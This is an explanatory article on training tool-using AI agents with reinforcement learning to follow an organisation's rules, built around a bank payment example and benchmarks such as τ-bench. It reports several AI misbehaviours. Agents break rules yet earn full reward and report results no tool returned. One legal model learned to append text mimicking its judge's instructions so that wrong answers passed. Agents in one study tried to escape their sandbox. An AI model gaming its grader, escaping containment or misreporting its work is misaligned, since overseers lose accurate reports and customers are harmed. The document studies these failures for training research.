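# Reinforcement learning for tool-using AI agents that must follow an organisation's rules

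## How a tool-using agent works and how reinforcement learning trains it

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. It calls a tool, which is outside software such as an account lookup or a payment service, reads the result, and then either calls another tool or answers. Banks, airlines and other organisations connect such agents to their private systems and require them to follow written rules, which together form the organisation's internal policy. The agents sometimes invent tools or details, confidently give wrong advice, or break a rule while doing what the customer asked.

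Reinforcement learning is one way to train such an agent. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can cover the rules as well as the task, so this method could remedy all three failures. An organisation also has simpler options, such as writing its rules into the agent's instructions without changing the model, or placing a check between the agent and the tools that blocks forbidden calls.

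### A payment at a bank

Consider a bank whose support agent has four tools. `get_account` returns a customer's balance and recent payments, `search_policy` looks up passages of the internal policy, `send_money` makes a payment, and `escalate_to_human` hands the case to a member of staff. The bank has five rules for the agent:

1. Verify the customer's identity before reading an account.
2. Pay only a payee the customer named.
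3. Get the customer's confirmation before paying.
4. Give no investment recommendations.
5. Escalate payments above $5,000 to a human.

A customer writes that she owes Northgate Plumbing $400 and wants to pay today. The agent asks for a one-time code, and the bank's chat software marks her as verified once she types the right one. The agent calls `get_account`, which returns her balance of $2,310. The agent then asks whether to send $400 to Northgate Plumbing, she says yes, and it calls `send_money`.

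All the model knows about `send_money` comes from a definition that the bank's developers wrote. In the format of OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "send_money",
  "description": "Pay a payee from the customer's account.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "account_id": {"type": "string"},
      "payee": {"type": "string"},
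      "amount_usd": {"type": "number"}
    },
    "required": ["account_id", "payee", "amount_usd"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The part under "parameters" is the schema. It lists the arguments, gives the type of each and marks which ones the call must include. OpenAI's software inserts such definitions into the model's instructions, so the model reads them as text, alongside the bank's five rules. A tool call is also text that the model generates: a structured request with an identifier, the name of a tool and its arguments. Slightly simplified, the payment request is:

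```json
{
  "call_id": "call_07",
  "name": "send_money",
  "arguments": {
    "account_id": "A-2041",
    "payee": "Northgate Plumbing",
    "amount_usd": 400
  }
}
```

No money has moved at this point. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The bank's application picks up the request, runs the payment code and returns a result under the same identifier:

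```json
{
  "call_id": "call_07",
  "output": {"status": "completed", "new_balance_usd": 1910}
}
```

The model reads this and replies that the $400 has gone to Northgate Plumbing and the balance is now $1,910. The application repeats the cycle of request, execution and result for as long as the model keeps producing tool calls. The model receives only the tool's definition and the result, not the payment code. Many organisations now connect tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard in which client software gets a list of tools from a server and sends each call to that server, but the model still only produces the calls and other software executes them.

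The "strict" setting makes the model's calls conform to the schema, so the amount will be a number and no argument will be missing. The schema can't show whether the customer named this payee or agreed to the payment. That information is elsewhere in the rollout, the record of every message, tool call and tool result in one attempt at a task.

### Why private tools are harder

Models see many public tools during their original training, but they first see the bank's `send_money` when the bank connects it. Anthropic publishes its own definitions for a few common operations, such as editing files and running shell commands. It describes these tools as "trained-in" because its Claude models were trained on thousands of successful runs that used exactly those definitions, and it says the models call them more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. However, Anthropic also says that most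 tool traffic goes to tools its customers define.

In-house tools cause other problems too. *Modeling User-System Behavior for Training-free Building of Private Domain Conversational Agents* (2025) lists inconsistent data formats, company jargon, closed environments with strict authentication, and governance requirements that involve several parts of the organisation. Tool names also affect how well agents perform. When *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced informative function names with "func" and a number, agents did worse on every dataset, slightly on one and severely on two others.

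Good documentation helps less than one might expect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, studied code libraries, which closely resemble private tools, and chose ones that the models had probably not seen in training. They gave each model the full specification of every function that a task required. On one of their two benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, then solved 39.04% of tasks at the first attempt, up from 29.95% without the specifications. Most of the remaining errors came from misusing the functions, such as skipping a conversion that the specification required or passing one argument to a function that takes three. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the experiment does show that a model can have the documentation and still fail to act on it.

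Practice material is also scarce. Thimmaraju, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *EnterpriseSynth*, point out that companies rarely have a faithful test copy of their internal systems, and that letting a model experiment on the live ones could corrupt data or breach compliance rules. Their pilot gives some evidence that unfamiliar interfaces are less of a handicap than they seem. They generated 45 training examples from the documentation of three public services and used them to train a very small model, with half a billion parameters. It then picked the right operation 40.0% of the time on five unpublished interfaces and 39.6% of the time on public interfaces outside its training set. However, the private test had only 30 questions, all about ordinary business systems such as procurement and ticketing, and such a small model may not have known the public services well before training. Picking the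 operation is also the easier part of the task, and accuracy fell from 48.9% to 21.3% on a stricter check that included the arguments.

### Learning from examples and from pairs

In reinforcement-learning research, a "policy" is the model's way of choosing its next action, given what has happened so far. A "policy update" therefore changes the model, not the bank's rules. From here on, *internal policy* means the organisation's written rules, and "policy" has its reinforcement-learning sense only in the names of methods.

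A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three kinds of training that developers apply after a model has learned from general text: supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from 2024, used about a million examples in the first stage, about a million pairs of responses in the second, and about ten thousand prompts in the third. Later recipes reorder and repeat the stages.

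Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example rollouts. For the bank, staff or a stronger model would write several thousand good conversations, including the one about the plumber. Training then raises the probability of every token the agent wrote in them. This quickly teaches the model the format of a call and the usual order of steps, but the model learns only from situations in the examples. If `send_money` succeeds in all of them, the model never sees what to do when the call returns "payee not found". Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, say that imitation falls short on error recovery, exploration and long tasks, and that this is why researchers turned to reinforcement learning.

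Preference optimisation consumes pairs. Take the conversation up to the moment before payment. In the preferred response the agent asks the customer to confirm, and in the rejected one it calls `send_money` at once. The usual method is DPO, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which trains on such pairs directly. Earlier methods first trained a separate model to predict which responses people prefer, and then used its predictions as rewards; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) counts the removal of that stage as the method's main simplification. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the starting model for reference. For each response, let Δ be the log-probability under the model in training minus the log-probability under the frozen copy. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

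loss = −log σ( β × (Δ of preferred − Δ of rejected) )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting that controls how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. Before training both Δs are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the preferred response's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected one's by 3, the loss falls to about 0.47. What comes out is a model that leans towards asking first.

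DPO learns from pairs of responses, one good and one rejected, while supervised fine-tuning learns only from good responses. But the pairs normally exist before training begins. As the model changes, it starts to make different mistakes, and the pairs may contain none of them.

### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score attempts at them, but no examples of good answers. Research on tool-using agents most often uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at the same task. A scorer gives each rollout a reward, GRPO compares that reward with the others in the group, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring rollouts more likely. The updated model then produces the next batch. For the bank, this training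 happens in a sandbox, a safe copy of the real tools and data.

The comparison yields a number called the advantage. For rollout *i* in a group,

advantage of *i* = (reward of *i* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the agent attempts the plumber task four times, and the scorer gives each attempt a 1 if only the right payment has left the account by the end.

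| Rollout | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified identity, read the account, got confirmation, paid Northgate Plumbing $400 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Verified identity, read the account, paid Northgate Plumbing $400 without asking for confirmation | 1 | +1 |
| C | Paid $400 to a payee the customer never named | 0 | −1 |
| D | Told the customer to visit a branch and paid nothing | 0 | −1 |

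The mean of 1, 1, 0 and 0 is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the group size, which gives advantages of ±0.87.) Training makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If only rollout A had succeeded, its advantage would have been 1.73 and the others' −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all four rollouts had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

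GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the agent wrote in a rollout, from the greeting to the payment. Tool results also appear in the rollout, but they come from the bank's software. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard remedy, which is to mask those tokens so that only the agent's own text affects the update; without the mask, training can become unstable. To keep changes to the model small, training also limits how much credit an update can gain by moving a token's probability away from its value at the time of the rollout, and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

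A model seems to learn better from answers it generates during training than from answers generated before training starts. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a simpler method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. The first used answers from the starting model, and the second used answers from the model as it changed. Results were similar early on, but the second version was clearly better later. GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely, did better still. Those experiments used a small model and two mathematics benchmarks.

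The same work also found that after reinforcement learning, the model's most frequent answer was right more often, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right did not rise. Training had mostly made the model more consistent at what it could already do. This result is from early 2024 and may not hold for much longer training runs, but part of it follows from the method, because GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that turns up in some rollout. If the bank's agent never asks for confirmation during training, a reward for asking can have no effect.

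### What a verifiable reward can see

*DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a second model trained to score answers. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the result. In the question-answering tasks of Zhou and colleagues, the program returns 1 if the final answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. For the bank, a program would compare the account records at the end of the rollout with those a correct payment would produce.

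Checking the records an agent changes is safer than judging the text it writes. *Learning What to Change* (2026) tested an educational agent that maintains students' study plans and progress records. The agent passed 169 of 180 trials when judged on its text alone, but it left the records correct in only 92. In training, a reward based on text would have reinforced rollouts that damaged records. It would also have given nearly every rollout in a group the same score, leaving GRPO almost nothing to compare.

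A check on the final records also misses some violations, as the four rollouts above show. A and B leave the same records, so they earn the same reward, although B broke the confirmation rule. Training then makes B's behaviour more likely, including paying without asking. The records can reveal a payment to the wrong payee or one the agent should have referred to a human, but breaches of the bank's other three rules leave no trace in them: reading an account too early, paying without confirmation and giving a share tip.

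Benchmarks show the same gap. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, examined rollouts from τ²-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks whose reward depends on the final state of the database and on what the agent tells the customer at the end. In one airline case, the agent cancelled two duplicate bookings as the customer wished and received the full reward of 1.0. But it repeatedly wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, and it made subjective remarks, both of which the airline's rules forbid. It also never looked the bookings up again to confirm the cancellations, although a tool call can fail silently. Sharma and colleagues used language models to extract the rules from the agent's instructions and judge the rollout against them, and they scored it 85 out of 100. The slips were minor and did the customer no harm, but none of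 them affected the reward.

The violations in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) are more serious. A language-model judge flagged 63 airline rollouts by the model Mistral-Large-3 for violations even though they had received full reward, and the researchers reviewed them and confirmed 60. In one, the agent offered an ineligible customer a $100 certificate. In another, it changed a flight's destination, which the rules forbid, and in a third, it quoted a total of $282 when the tool results implied $542.

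How many rule violations an outcome reward misses depends on the rules and the task. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found that on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, 95–99% of the successful rollouts it used for training broke none of the rules its checker covered. A forbidden change to a booking usually also makes the final database wrong, so the run fails the task and goes unrewarded, even though the reward doesn't check the rules. The figure varies with the model. In an earlier experiment with a different model on the same airline tasks, 17 of 98 successful runs broke a rule. On AgentDojo, another benchmark, 71 of 570 successful training rollouts contained a violation, and 41 of those 71 were in its banking tasks. In 26 of the 71, the forbidden call made the change that the task required, so an outcome reward reinforces that call.

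## What counts as an invented call, wrong advice or a rule violation

Invented calls, wrong advice and rule violations each take several forms. At the bank they would look like this:

| Failure | Form | Example at the bank | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented call | Nonexistent tool | The agent calls `refund_fee`, which the bank does not have | Software: look the name up in the tool list |
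| | Irrelevant tool | The customer asks for her balance and the agent calls `search_policy` | Judgement, unless the task comes with an answer key |
| | Undefined parameter | The agent adds a "currency" argument to `send_money` | Software: compare the call with the schema |
| | Ungrounded value | The agent pays from account A-2014, a number that appears nowhere in the rollout | Software for copied values, judgement for values the agent must work out |
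| | Fabricated result | The agent reports that the $400 has gone, but it never called `send_money` | Software can search for the call, once someone or something has recognised the claim |
| Wrong advice | False statement made with confidence | The agent promises a refund if the payee is wrong, but the bank only tries to recover the money | Mostly judgement |
| Rule violation | Forbidden action | The agent pays $6,000 itself | Software: compare the amount with the limit |
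| | Skipped or misordered step | The agent reads the account before verifying the customer, or pays without confirmation | Software for steps that leave a record, judgement for what the customer agreed to |
| | Forbidden statement | The agent recommends a technology fund | Judgement |

One act can appear in several rows. For example, paying a company the customer never mentioned uses an ungrounded value and breaks the rule about payees.

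Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, distinguish choosing a wrong tool (one that does not exist or does not suit the task) from calling the right tool with undefined parameters or ungrounded values. Four recent strong models chose a wrong tool for 3.9–8.6% of requests. When the researchers replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under a different name, the rate rose to 19.6–31.4%. Further tests suggest that this happens because models expect particular tool names. Even with no tool list, they tended to produce the same name repeatedly, and they made more errors when the real tool had a different name. An organisation's private tools will often have names that the model does not expect.

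An agent fabricates a result when it reports a payment, a balance or an error that no tool returned. Checking calls against the schema cannot prevent this, because the agent may not have made a faulty call.

Wrong advice is a false or unsupported statement about the customer's affairs, the bank's services or its rules. It is confident if the agent shows no doubt, doesn't check the point and doesn't pass the case to a person. In the refund example, the agent may make every tool call correctly and obey all five rules, but a customer who believes the promise may check the payee less carefully. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents written in Java, searches replies for text patterns that suggest made-up identifiers, quotations or amounts. A search like that could catch a wrong balance but would probably miss a wrong explanation of the refund rules.

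A rule violation is an action, omission or statement that the internal policy forbids, whether or not the customer gets what she wanted. Omissions matter because many rules require the agent to take a step, such as identifying the customer or asking for confirmation. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) analysed the rules of three simulated companies and found that these procedural requirements made up about two thirds of the airline's rules and nearly all of the retailer's and the telecom company's. A strict order of steps mattered mainly at the telecom company, where it applied to 54% of the requirements.

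An agent can also break a rule without being able to tell that it is doing so. Suppose the bank's compliance team has frozen payments to a company, but the list of frozen companies is in a system that none of the agent's four tools can read. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested five models on 60 risky cases in which the deciding fact was missing, and each model broke the rule in 54 to 59 of them. Training an agent to follow the rule more faithfully would not supply the missing fact. The bank would have to give the agent access to the list or check payments against it outside the model.

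### What software can settle

Software can check recorded facts with certainty, such as a tool's name, an amount or the order of two calls, but someone still has to decide exactly what the rule requires. *AgentTrustCI* gives the example of a product request that the agent should answer by looking up the item directly. An agent that searches the catalogue first can return the right description and still break that requirement. The process owner decides whether the extra search matters.

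Confirmation is harder to check, because the same call can be right after one conversation and wrong after another. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) placed a language model between an airline agent and its tools to approve or block each change to the records. On tasks that required a change, the agent succeeded in 26% of runs when the checking model could read the conversation, and in none of 104 runs when it could not. *LEANGUARD* (2026) replayed finished customer-service runs through formal rules, but it could give only a lower bound for unauthorised calls because the rules could not check consent after the event.

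Even with the whole conversation available, people can disagree about what counts as consent. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, compared their rule-checking program with a language-model judge on about 160 calls that changed records, and the two disagreed on 77. The researchers then went back to the transcripts:

- In 30 cases the judge had made a factual error. It ruled, for instance, that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window.
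- In 43 cases the program and the judge interpreted the confirmation rule differently. Most of these turned on whether one "yes" covers several changes that the agent has announced together, and the rest on how the agent must list the details before asking.
- In 3 cases the program had missed a real violation, and 1 case remained unresolved.

A program is therefore better for dates and amounts, but more computing power will not settle what "confirm" means. The bank could remove much of the doubt by rewriting its rule to require a separate confirmation for each payment.

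Rules about what an agent says are even harder to check automatically. The program in *NOMOS* does not cover them, and Kang and colleagues note that their checking model would not independently catch an agent that promises a refund without calling the tool that issues it.

### How τ-bench and τ²-bench work

The most widely used tests of rule-following agents avoid most of these judgements by checking the result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent a policy document and tools that read and change a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that describe what the customer wants. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one a correct solution would have produced. It can also check whether the agent told the customer the required facts. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, and the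 agent passes if it leaves the database in the correct state.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the original retail and airline settings and added a telecom company. The airline has 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks, and its agent has six tools that read data and six that change it. In the telecom setting, the simulated customer also has tools, which operate a simulated phone. A task might begin with the phone in airplane mode, so the agent has to talk the customer through turning off airplane mode. The program then checks whether the phone has service. Barres and colleagues combined small faults like this into 2,285 tasks and chose 114 of them for the standard test.

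This method is inexpensive and repeatable, but the simulated customer and the answer key can both be wrong. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 40% of retail conversations, including critical errors in 12%. In the telecom setting, where the simulated phone limits what the customer can do, the figures were 16% and 6%. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in the grading or instructions of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks.

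The simulated tools may also carry out any well-formed call, including one that the rules forbid, as *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains. For one low-cost agent, 78% of failures left the records in a wrong state without any tool returning an error message to warn the agent.

### Succeeding every time

An agent that handles a request correctly once may fail on the next attempt. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. For a task that the agent solves 80% of the time, with independent attempts,

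pass^4 = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

Coding benchmarks often report pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same task, pass@4 is 0.998. That is useful if someone can pick out the successful attempt, but when an agent makes payments for a bank, a correct fourth payment doesn't undo three wrong ones.

In practice researchers don't know the true success rate. They run each task n times, count the c successes and calculate

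pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If 8 of 10 runs succeed, pass^4 is 70/210, or 0.33. This is lower than 0.41 because 8 out of 10 is only an estimate of the success rate, and raising an uncertain estimate to the fourth power gives too high an answer on average.

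A benchmark averages pass^k over tasks that differ in difficulty. If an agent always solves one task and solves another 60% of the time, its average success rate is 80% and its average pass^4 is (1 + 0.13) / 2, or about 0.56. If it solved both tasks 80% of the time, its average pass^4 would be only about 0.41. In the *POLICYGUIDE* experiments, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 64% of airline attempts and had a pass^4 of 46%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^4 would have been only about 17%, so its failures must have clustered on certain tasks. An organisation can send requests of that kind to its staff.

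### Current scores

The best telecom scores on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, an undated leaderboard, are close to perfect, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, at 98.9%. But in the *POLICYGUIDE* experiments, GPT-5.4 solved only 38.4% of telecom attempts without extra help. The gap probably comes from differences in set-up, such as how long the model may reason or which model plays the customer, so a score is hard to interpret without those details.

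Newer tasks leave more room for improvement. Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, has released τ³-bench, which corrects errors in the earlier settings and adds voice calls and large collections of internal documents. Its banking tasks are the closest public equivalent to the bank's support agent. When Sierra introduced them, the best agent succeeded in about 37% of attempts. Qwen3.8 Max leads a later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. That page is undated too, so newer models may have done better.

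### Passing a task while breaking a rule

None of these scores measures compliance directly, as Yao and colleagues acknowledged in 2024. Yu and colleagues measured how often an agent passes while breaking a rule. They ran Gemma-4-26B, a small open model, 250 times on the airline tasks and checked the results against 16 rules they had written by hand. Of the 98 runs that passed, 17 broke a rule, which is the figure *Policy-Verified Self-Training* quotes. On the retail tasks, 52 of 239 passing runs broke a rule.

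Many of those violations depend on the meaning of "confirm". If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the counts fall to about 9 of 98 for the airline and 24 of 239 for the retailer. A larger open model, Llama-3.3-70B, passed 57 airline runs and broke a rule in 11 of them under either interpretation. These counts are probably too low because the 16 rules leave out parts of the airline's policy.

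Some violations are hard to classify, as a disputed case in *Soteria* (2026) shows. GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. *Soteria* treats the upgrade as a workaround that the rules do not permit, but the run received full credit. Because an upgrade changes the booking record, a full match with the benchmark's solution suggests that the solution also included an upgrade. If so, the disagreement is about what the airline's rules allow. The agent also never checked whether any of the flights had already been flown, and this could not be detected from the final records.

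In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) looked for omissions of this kind. A near miss is a run in which the agent makes the right change without first looking up a fact that the rules depend on. Suppose an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. A customer says she booked this morning, and the agent cancels without opening the booking. If she told the truth, the database ends up correct and the agent passes, even though it would also have cancelled if she had lied.

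The audit starts from code that an earlier system, ToolGuard, generates from the written rules, with one set of checks for each tool that changes records. It replays these checks for every call to such a tool in a finished run. When a check needs a fact, the audit searches the agent's earlier tool results for it. The fact can come from any tool, but a statement by the customer does not count. If the fact is missing and the run still ended in the correct state, the audit reports a near miss.

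Rabinovich and colleagues applied this to six models, each with 200 runs on a corrected version of the airline tasks. Near misses made up 8.4% (Qwen2.5-72B) to 17.3% (GPT-5-chat) of the runs in which the agent changed a record. The most common near miss was changing a flight without checking that the new one was available. Models with fewer open violations did not reliably have fewer near misses, so a low violation count is poor evidence that an agent checks its facts.

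The percentages depend on how accurately the audit detects near misses. One of the researchers read about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of them. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these findings completely, but code written by GPT-5.1-Codex flagged 17–20%, mostly false alarms. Agents most often skipped the flight-status tool, one of two look-up tools the researchers had added to the benchmark. The audit does not check confirmations or rules about what the agent may say, so it covers only some of the violations that a correct result can hide.

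Newer models also skip look-ups. In the *POLICYGUARD* experiments, on tasks that required changing the records, GPT-5.4 made 33.8% of its changes after skipping a required look-up, compared with 14.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures count individual calls rather than whole runs, so they can't show whether the problem has grown or shrunk since the models that Rabinovich and colleagues tested.

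## Building a practice environment and crediting the right call

The bank's agent will get many of its practice attempts wrong, so it needs a sandbox instead of the live systems. Live tools also limit requests, which is one reason *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) tests agents on mock versions of 281 production tools.

### Copying the tools

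One approach is for the bank's developers to write working replicas of `get_account` and `send_money` that take the same arguments and return the same fields and errors as the real ones, but use a practice database of invented customers. A payment then lowers the customer's balance, and the next `get_account` call returns the new balance.

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) built replicas of Gmail, Slack and three other office services and compared their behaviour with requests and responses recorded from real accounts. The comparison exposed 11 recurring kinds of bug in the replicas and 65 quirks of the real services. These problems appeared even though the services have extensive public documentation, so a bank copying its own in-house tools should expect surprises too.

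Having a language model simulate the tools takes less work. In the *ParaAgent* (2026) emulator, a program checks that the tool exists and that the call fits its schema, a model trained on 241,949 real requests and responses writes a plausible answer, and a cache stores the answer for reuse.

Reusing answers also makes training more stable, as *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) explains. If the emulated `get_account` returns a balance of $2,310 in one rollout and $150 in another, the same $400 payment succeeds in the first and fails in the second. Training then both encourages and discourages the same decision to pay.

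Emulators can also be too vague. In a test that replayed 50 recorded interactions, *MCP-Persona* (2026) found that a baseline emulator returned generic error messages instead of the server's specific codes. Some emulators also keep no database, so there are no final records from which to compute a verifiable reward. A replica is the better choice for payments.

### Tasks, customers and resets

With the tools in place, the bank can build training tasks much like those in τ-bench:

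1. A program picks an invented customer and a goal, such as paying Northgate Plumbing $400.
2. It makes the correct calls on a copy of the database and saves the result as the answer key. This also proves that the task is possible.
3. A language model plays the customer, knowing the goal and a few facts such as the one-time code.
4. Before each rollout, software restores the database to the same starting point. Otherwise the second rollout would begin with $400 less in the account, and GRPO would be comparing attempts at different tasks.
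5. After the rollout, a program compares the database with the answer key.

Researchers have begun to automate the first two steps. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) names three systems that generate customer requests together with the code and databases behind the tools. But the answer key needs protection. Li and colleagues stored theirs where the agent had no permission to read it, and still saw agents try to escape the sandbox.

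The sandbox is also useful for supervised fine-tuning. If a strong model writes the example conversations without running the calls, some will contain calls that would have failed. It is safer to have the model work in the sandbox, where its calls execute, and keep only the rollouts that end in the correct state. This is called rejection fine-tuning. Like other checks on the final records, this filter misses skipped confirmations, so the bank would need a separate checker for them.

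### A support agent's sandbox at Uber

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticAI-Supervisor, a training platform from Uber AI Solutions. Its example is a customer-support agent with emulated tools. Some tools only read the customer's profile, orders and earlier contacts, or the company's policies. Others issue refunds, order replacements, open tickets or lock an account after suspected fraud. Locking an account also cancels its pending orders. The scenarios include deliberate failures, missing data and ambiguous tool results. Each rollout runs in its own container, so nothing carries over to the next.

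The reward has three parts. The first compares the final state with an answer key, ignoring the order of actions but counting duplicates, so a duplicate refund would fail. The second checks for forbidden values, unexpected new records and claims in the reply that no tool result supports. The third scores efficiency, for example by penalising repeated calls and unnecessary steps.

Arora and colleagues added the second part because, when they rewarded only the outcome, the agent misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the rewarded rollouts, and about 3.8% of rollouts contained fabrications. They don't say how many rollouts they examined or exactly what counted as misrepresentation, so these figures are hard to compare with the benchmark results above. The design is useful, but they give no results from before and after training, so the work provides no evidence that the resulting agents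 break fewer rules.

### Two enterprise trainings by Scale

The AI company Scale used GRPO to train open Qwen3 models on private data for an insurer and a law firm (Chan, Kalmath and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops*).

| | Insurer | Law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Turn a question about financial data into a database query | Find the relevant clauses in a long contract and answer a question |
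| Tools | None | Page selection, text search and semantic search |
| Data | 506 examples written by experts | About 4,000 questions on 30 contracts, with answers checked by lawyers |
| Reward | The query returns the correct result | A judge model finds the answer equivalent to the reference |
| Best untrained model | 21.9% (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 79.6% (GPT-5) |
| After training | 40.6% or 46.9% | 83.6% |

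In Chan and colleagues' main text, accuracy for the insurer more than doubles, from 18.8% to 40.6%, but their summary gives the final figure as 46.9%. All three percentages are rounded multiples of 1/32, so the test may have had as few as 32 questions, in which case the two final figures differ by only two correct answers.

The legal models gained 17 to 29 percentage points over their untrained versions and beat models fine-tuned on GPT-5's answers by about 10 points. When a contract did not contain the answer, the trained model flagged this 79% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5 and 5% for the fine-tuned model. The comparison models date from 2025, so the advantage may not hold against current ones.

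Both projects measured accuracy, and the legal one also measured made-up answers. Neither measured compliance with an internal policy, and neither agent could change a customer's records.

The legal project also shows how a reward can fail. During an early training run, the model learned to end its answers with a sentence declaring the question unanswerable, formatted to look like part of the judge's instructions, which led the judge to accept wrong answers. Between training steps 100 and 300, the model's score rose from 71% to 90% with the original judge but fell from 56% to 32% with a judge whose instructions guarded against the trick.

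### Where practice differs from real work

**The tools change.** The bank may rename an argument or add a tool similar to an existing one after it has built the sandbox. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, after such changes. In one set of 200 tasks, 45 previously correct calls became wrong. A check against the schema caught all 45, and sending the errors back to the model repaired 33. In another set of 300 tasks, with milder changes, 22 calls became wrong, of which the check caught 20 and the model repaired 19. The researchers invented the changes, but 9 of the 11 real updates they examined from Notion and Stripe were similar.

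Training can make an agent more dependent on the tools it was trained with. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained one small model by supervised fine-tuning and another with GRPO, then changed the tools. The GRPO model handled misleading names and messages redirecting it to a new tool better than the fine-tuned model did. But both did badly when two tools had to run in the opposite order, even though the documentation gave the new order. If the bank reverses two steps in a procedure, updating the documentation may not be enough to make the agent follow the new order.

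*MultiVerse* (2026) builds its tasks from operations that its simulated services support, and by default those services never go down, so every task has a solution. This keeps test scores comparable, but training on such tasks teaches an agent that it can always finish. When Lv and colleagues made an essential tool fail and left no alternative, the fine-tuned model ignored the error. The model trained with GRPO often acknowledged the error but made up an answer anyway, which Lv and colleagues attribute to rewards that assume every task is solvable.

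They tested a remedy on the fine-tuned model. When 30% of the training examples contained disruptions, including failures that should end in a refusal, correct refusals rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. Accuracy on altered but solvable tasks stayed within 10 points of the normal level, so the model had not learned to refuse everything. They did not test the remedy with reinforcement learning, but the bank could try it by including tasks in which `send_money` is unavailable and the right outcome is an unchanged database and an honest reply.

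**Simulated customers are too helpful.** Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. The models also tended to give all the details at once and complained less. An agent that practises with them gets little experience of asking for a missing payee or calming an annoyed customer.

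The choice of simulated user can affect what training achieves. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small chat assistant with GRPO, varying only the simulated user. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with a role-playing model as its user did no better than the original, winning 51% of comparisons, while the assistant trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%. These were general conversations without tools, and a separate benchmark showed no clear difference on mathematics and coding, where answers are either right or wrong.

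The bank could fine-tune a simulated customer on its own chat records, but that may not be enough to make it realistic. Four specialised user models in the τ-bench study resembled people no better than the best general-purpose models did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think the specialised models had trouble following the detailed task instructions.

### Which call deserves the credit

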